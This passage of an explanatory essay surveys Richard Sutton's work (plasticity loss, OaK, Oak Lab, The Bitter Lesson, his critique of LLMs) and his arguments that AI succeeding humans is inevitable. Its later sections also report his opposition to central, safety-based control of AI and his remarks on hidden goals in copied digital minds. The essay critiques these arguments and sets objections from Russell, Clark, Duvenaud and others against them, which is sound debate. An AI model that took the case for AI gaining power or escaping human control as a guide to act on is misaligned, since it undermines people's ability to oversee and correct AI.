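Later work suggests that remedies for plasticity loss do not transfer easily between settings. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) studied agents that learn only from data generated by their current policy. Several methods that had worked elsewhere failed, while methods that keep pulling the network back towards a fresh starting state helped consistently. These results fit the general idea behind continual backpropagation better than any particular algorithm.

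### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Khurram Javed, one of his former students, think an agent cannot learn everything it needs before it is put to use, which makes loss of plasticity a more serious problem. They call this idea the "big world hypothesis". According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they believe that no agent or simulator can come close to matching the complexity of the real world. Whatever an agent knows is therefore only approximate, and it has to keep correcting it.

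This holds even if the world stays the same. If the driver can remember only fifty junctions, the best policy is to remember the nearest fifty and replace them after moving to another district, even though the city hasn't changed. A better memory would help, but no driver could remember every junction, along with the traffic and what all the other drivers are about to do.

Researchers have usually studied this idea by artificially limiting the agent's size, which leaves open whether a bigger agent would escape the problem. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treated the agent as part of the world it is learning about, which constrains it however large it is. On this view, the hypothesis doesn't depend on the limits of today's computers. The argument doesn't show how much an agent loses in practice when it stops learning, which surely depends on the task. A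 chess program can stop learning after training and still beat every human because the rules never change, but an office assistant would have to deal with new colleagues and projects every month.

Sutton also concludes from the hypothesis that designers can't decide in advance which concepts an agent will need, so the agent must form new ones while it is running. "You have to be able to get more complex," he said of such agents in a lecture at MIT, reported by The Tech (2026).

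### OaK

Sutton's design for such an agent is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". It began as step 11 of the Alberta Plan, and he presented a fuller version in a 2025 talk. In the summary in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every part of the agent learns continually, and every weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. The agent also creates its own abstractions. This is Sutton's answer to the question he, Precup and Singh had mostly left open in 1999, of where useful options come from. The process has five steps, which the driver can again illustrate:

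1. The agent constructs a new feature from signals it already has. One such feature might be high whenever the car is on a fast road.
2. If the feature seems useful enough, the agent sets itself the subtask of reaching a situation where the feature is high. Ordinary rewards still count, so it isn't worth crossing the whole city to find a fast road.
3. The agent learns an option that solves the subtask.
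4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the car will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with this model, so it can now treat getting to a fast road as a single move.

All five steps run at the same time. The agent keeps a record of how useful everything has been. If a model never helps with planning, the agent eventually deletes it, along with its option and subtask, and tries another feature. What the agent learns can also lead to better features, which lead to new subtasks. According to galtay, who took notes on the 2025 talk, Sutton expects this cycle to produce higher and higher levels of abstraction, limited only by computing power.

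The Alberta Plan also included a way to combine options, which it compared to playing a chord on a keyboard. An agent with one option for reaching a fast road and another for reaching a petrol station could combine them to look for a petrol station on a fast road, and could weight one more heavily than the other.

Sutton wants the models to hold high-level knowledge. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026, he criticised the common idea of a world model as a simulator of low-level physics. He said a model should be able to answer a question like "if I take this job, will I be happy?" In the same talk, he admitted that OaK cannot be built yet, although the cycle is complete in theory (reported in Chinese by Hu, 2026, in *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton*).

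Each step depends on the one before, so an agent that constructs poor features will set itself pointless subtasks and spend its time learning options and models that it never uses. It can delete them afterwards, but there are far more possible features than it could try, so it needs a way to generate promising ones. The same problem arises in step 2 of the Alberta Plan. Until someone demonstrates the whole cycle on a hard task, it is an open question whether the agent would find useful abstractions quickly enough for the design to be practical.

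### Oak Lab

Six days before that talk, Sutton and Javed announced that they had left Keen to found Oak Lab. Sutton praised Carmack and said that the two companies shared a belief in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience at run time. He said he and Javed left because they wanted to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas rather than more tweaks.

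Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that can learn and plan in real time on only 20 watts, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and 20 watts is roughly what a human brain uses. To save computing and energy, Oak Lab's algorithms learn from each experience as it happens, without storing or replaying data. This follows from the Alberta Plan's rule that every moment should be alike. The drawback is that the algorithms can't replay stored experiences to learn more from each one, as many deep reinforcement learning systems do and as Lin's agents did in the 1990s.

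Little is known about Oak Lab's finances or results. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Cole, 2026) described the lab as still in its earliest stages and gave no figure for its funding.

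## What does he argue about today's AI and about AI taking over from humans?

Sutton was arguing about the direction of AI research before LLMs became popular. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat, by a large margin, methods that rely on what people know about a problem.

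His explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but most projects are too short for researchers to notice. If computing power seems fixed, adding human knowledge looks like the only way to do better, and at first it helps. But it takes up the researchers' time and tends to complicate a program in ways that make it benefit less from faster computers later.

The essay gives four cases. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through huge numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on such knowledge even less. In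 vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but modern neural networks do much better without being told to look for these features.

Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that can use almost any amount of computation. He argued that designers should build in ways of making discoveries rather than the discoveries themselves. The evidence isn't quite as clear as the essay suggests. He acknowledged that vision networks still have convolution built in, which reflects the designers' assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. He has since called the lesson an observation about one period of history that may not hold for the next 70 years.

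### Do LLMs follow the lesson?

Many people took the essay as a reason to build ever larger LLMs, since these turn enormous amounts of computation into ability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this reading to Sutton in September 2025, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. Sutton replied that LLMs scale with computation, up to the limits of the internet, but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, and cited AlphaZero, which surpassed AlphaGo without training on human games. He was more cautious at MIT in May 2026, where, according to The Tech, he said "we just have to see" whether something will replace LLMs.

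The popular reading fits the essay at least as well as Sutton's own. In 2019 he counted speech recognition as a victory for general methods because it used "learning on huge training sets", though people had supplied the recordings and transcripts. He was warning then against knowledge that researchers program in by hand. He claimed only later that human data has the same weakness, and AlphaZero is the only one of his examples that really supports this. Go is also an unusually favourable case. In Synced's *Interview with Dr.Richard Sutton*, from January 2017, Sutton himself said that self-play needs the rules of the game, and that real life doesn't provide them.

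### The case against LLMs

Sutton's first objection is that LLMs learn to imitate people, predicting what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel argued that a network could hardly predict trillions of words without forming a model of the world. Sutton answered that it is the people being mimicked who have the model. An LLM trained on everything ever written about the driver's city could predict what a local would say about the ring road at eight in the morning. But if the road turned out to be empty, the LLM would not be surprised, in Sutton's sense, because nothing in the network would change as a result.

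He also says that LLMs have no goals. He follows the AI pioneer John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that predicting the next word is a goal, but Sutton rejected this because a prediction does not influence which word comes next. Without a goal, he said, there is no right thing to say, so an LLM can't check what it has learned or treat it as knowledge to build on.

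Patel's best reply was that LLMs had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they apparently had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that such a system has a goal, but said mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world responds. He had also told Communications of the ACM that developers use reinforcement learning tools in LLMs, both to train them on people's ratings and in what he thinks they wrongly call "reasoning". His point about goals therefore applies much better to the first stage of training, in which the network only predicts text, than to the finished systems.

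The third objection, that LLMs stop learning once people start using them, is the strongest. Patel pointed out that a model can detect halfway through a problem that its approach is wrong and start again. But this adjustment lasts only while the text is in the model's context window, and Patel agreed that an AI with human-level abilities would have to keep learning on the job.

They disagreed mainly about where to start. Patel asked why developers couldn't take an LLM and add learning from experience. Sutton said nothing rules this out in principle, but in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and lose to those with more scalable methods. He admitted that he was speculating about why this happens.

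Patel also argued that people start by imitating. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but called imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which humans share with other animals. When Patel said that researchers should study what makes humans special, since no other animal can go to the moon, Sutton answered that understanding a squirrel would take them almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. The success of LLMs is some evidence for Patel's view, because developers got machines to handle language and difficult mathematics before they could build anything like a squirrel. Sutton said he had been surprised by the success of neural networks with language.

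Sutton and David Silver set out their alternative in a 2025 paper, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes it as a shift from learning only from human data to learning from an AI's own interactions and observations. Sutton said in a speech in Shanghai that September that human data was reaching its limits. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), his examples of the new approach were AlphaGo's famously creative "move 37" and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad.

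He sees some value in LLMs, and said on Sequoia Capital's podcast in 2026 that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he and Khurram Javed called synthetic data, which developers generate artificially to train AI, "a big mistake". Their objection follows from their big world hypothesis.

### Can generative AI make discoveries?

In June 2026, Sutton made a more specific and more easily tested claim in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech to a meeting on AI in science and mathematics. He retold an old joke about a reviewer who finds a researcher's work both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He said this was true of all generative AI, including LLMs. He argued that when output follows the training data, it is good because the human work it draws on was good. Output that departs from the data does so at random,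 so it is novel but has no particular reason to be good.

Sutton said discovery takes three steps: producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the best. He credited the idea to earlier thinkers, including Donald Campbell and Daniel Dennett. Generative AI produces variations, but supervised learning gives it no way to evaluate them while it is running. A user who asks for ten pictures and picks one is doing the evaluation for it. A clear objective, such as checkmate or a valid proof, can allow evaluation without a person.

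Sutton exempted several systems that have such an objective, including AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He also said developers had extended some language models beyond supervised learning. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real* therefore reported his claim as being about "ordinary" generative AI.

Claude Code is the most relevant example here because it runs on an LLM. Sutton said all the systems on his list had found things that were both novel and good. Claude Code can also test its own work, since a program either runs correctly or fails.

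His own example therefore refutes his broad claim that AI built on an LLM cannot make real discoveries. It doesn't refute his narrower claim that supervised learning alone is not enough, because Anthropic also trains its models with reinforcement learning. AlphaProof doesn't refute that claim either, because DeepMind trained it with reinforcement learning to find proofs that a computer can check.

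Sutton's argument for the narrower version is weak, though, because he assumes that whatever a network doesn't take from its data must be random. A network that has learned to multiply from examples can give the correct product of two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, which is neither copied nor random. Human writing is also full of judgments about which proofs work and which theories fail. A network that learns to predict such writing probably learns to make some of those judgments itself, at least roughly. How far this would go without reinforcement learning is an open question.

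These systems also leave open whether AI can carry out the whole process of discovery on its own, which is what Sutton wants. The Decoder pointed out that nobody knows how well the approach will work beyond games, programming and other tasks with a clear test. A computer can check a formal proof, but testing a theory in biology may take years of experiments.

However, the evidence now favours Patel on where to start. Anthropic trained the model behind Claude Code on human text and then added reinforcement learning. Sutton had advised against that combination, yet he says Claude Code is capable of true discovery. Another approach may still overtake this one, but "dead end" is a poor description of it so far.

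### Why he thinks succession will happen

Sutton expects AI eventually to become more capable and powerful than present-day humans. He gave a keynote called "AI Succession" in Shanghai in July 2023, and in the interview with Patel he stated the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run, and there is no consensus about it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
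3. They will not stop at human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because people who stayed in charge by improving their own minds would also count as successors.

Patel accepted all four steps, but each is open to question. The lack of a world government makes it hard to stop AI development, but countries can agree on limits without agreeing on much else. Sutton discussed inevitability with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, at a Toronto conference in June 2023. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* lists as a point of agreement that technological progress often looks inevitable but that culture and individual decisions can change its course.

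The claim that researchers will come to understand intelligence is doubtful for a different reason. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that people can neither fully explain nor predict what is happening inside today's AI systems. Developers might therefore build a superintelligence without understanding it, which would not prevent succession but would make it more dangerous. According to The Tech, Sutton hopes for a design whose core would fit into about five pages of code. But people might understand the code without understanding what an agent has learned, and *The Bitter Lesson* describes the contents of minds as "irredeemably complex".

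In *AI*, Stuart Russell (2024), who worked on a rival to options in the 1990s, agrees that people have to plan for AI that exceeds human abilities. But he thinks human control is essential and rejects the idea that AI should replace people. If Russell is right that control is possible, the most intelligent beings need not end up with the most power. Agüera y Arcas challenged the link between intelligence and power more directly. He said there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and that people who fear this are thinking in terms of dominance. Sutton agreed and said he was looking for ways to avoid dominance. That is hard to reconcile with his fourth step, unless the more intelligent can gain power without using it to dominate anyone.

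### Should people welcome it?

Sutton accepts that even if succession is certain, it may not be good, and he told Patel that the possible outcomes include bad ones. He has separate reasons for encouraging people to welcome it. One is that humans have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, so creating intelligence would be a triumph of that effort.

Sutton also argues from the point of view of the universe. Dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. People can have children without understanding how a child's mind works, but Sutton expects designers to understand the minds they make and be able to improve them. He thinks humanity should be proud of starting this stage. But a change can be important without being good for those who live through it. Clark's objection also applies here, because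 people do not yet understand the AI they are making.

Sutton also says that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship is little reassurance, because the Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing over power to them. When Sutton said he was open to change because the present state of the world is "pretty bad", Patel pointed out that Russians who wanted the tsar gone still had reason to ask what would come next.

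The most serious objection to welcoming succession is that the successors may not share human values. Patel suggested treating AI as parents treat their children. Parents don't plan a child's whole life, but they try to raise someone honest who will refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel said there probably aren't, but that parents manage to teach children values anyway. Sutton then accepted the idea of teaching general principles. He added that change should be voluntary and that children will always develop some values that their parents find strange.

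His answer doesn't remove the worry, because parents can accept strange values in their children partly because the children still need food, air and other people. An AI might need none of these. It is also unclear how the change could be voluntary if it is inevitable. According to Sutton's own argument, people who refused would still lose power to the more intelligent. He told Patel that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. That is true, but it is not a good reason to give up the influence they have.

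*Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines* (Meckien, 2024) introduces a talk in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that power is never used. A well-treated pet is in this position. Sutton applies a similar argument to the machines. In Toronto he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that some of them should be more like citizens than tools, though he did not mean systems like self-driving cars.

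### Fear and control

Sutton thinks people are afraid of AI largely because it is new. In the University of Alberta profile, he compared AI to newcomers. He said people have always feared newcomers, who "take the jobs we didn't want to do anyway". In a 2023 talk, he traced the fear to encounters between tribes, in which the stronger often enslaved or killed the weaker. The Korean blogger fishpoint summarises this talk in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*.

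The two comparisons support different conclusions about whether to fear AI. Human newcomers usually have no more power than the people already there, so fear of them is often mere prejudice. But the weaker tribes in Sutton's other example had good reason to be afraid, and by his fourth step humans will be the weaker side.

By September 2025 Sutton was saying that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it. He may be right about some of them. In May 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and some commentators suspected a public relations exercise. But more than 100 professors of AI signed it too, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award before Sutton did. The danger could also be real even if some people have a motive for spreading fear of it.

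His objection to central control of AI follows from his politics. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) argues that with AI, as with people, the world should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation. People live together without being made to share the same goals, and he thinks AIs could join them on similar terms. He also considers it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones, and asks who would have the right to choose them. This is a reasonable warning about giving one company or government the power to set every AI's goals.

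The computer scientist David Duvenaud thinks decentralised competition is itself the danger. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises his warning that AI could quietly outcompete people in every part of society without any machine seizing power. In an interview with the podcaster Wilbin, Duvenaud compared humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. People cooperate partly because they need each other's labour. Sutton's proposal doesn't explain why AIs would go on cooperating with people whose work they no longer needed.

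Sutton sees a danger of hidden goals, at least for AIs. He told Patel that a digital mind might send out copies of itself to learn new things and then absorb what they learned. That knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals that would change or even destroy the original mind, and he expects this to become a major concern. Humans who rely on AI face much the same problem.

### When does he expect it?

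Sutton's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed less than the field has. In the abstract of a 2016 talk, he wrote that superintelligence was "not imminent" but might well arrive "within our lifetimes". In January 2017 he told Synced that researchers might have the algorithms for strong AI, meaning AI with general human-like intelligence, by 2030. He added that even if adequate hardware existed by then, they might need another ten years. In July 2026, according to Hu, he said that artificial general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

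His range has therefore moved from about 2030–2040 to about 2031–2046. The two forecasts are not exactly comparable, since the first was about algorithms and the second about the arrival of the technology. Still, he does not seem to have brought his date forward in those nine years, even though LLMs went from obscurity to gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. This is consistent with his view that LLMs lack most of what intelligence needs. His latest date depends on continual learning, which he says researchers have not yet made reliable.
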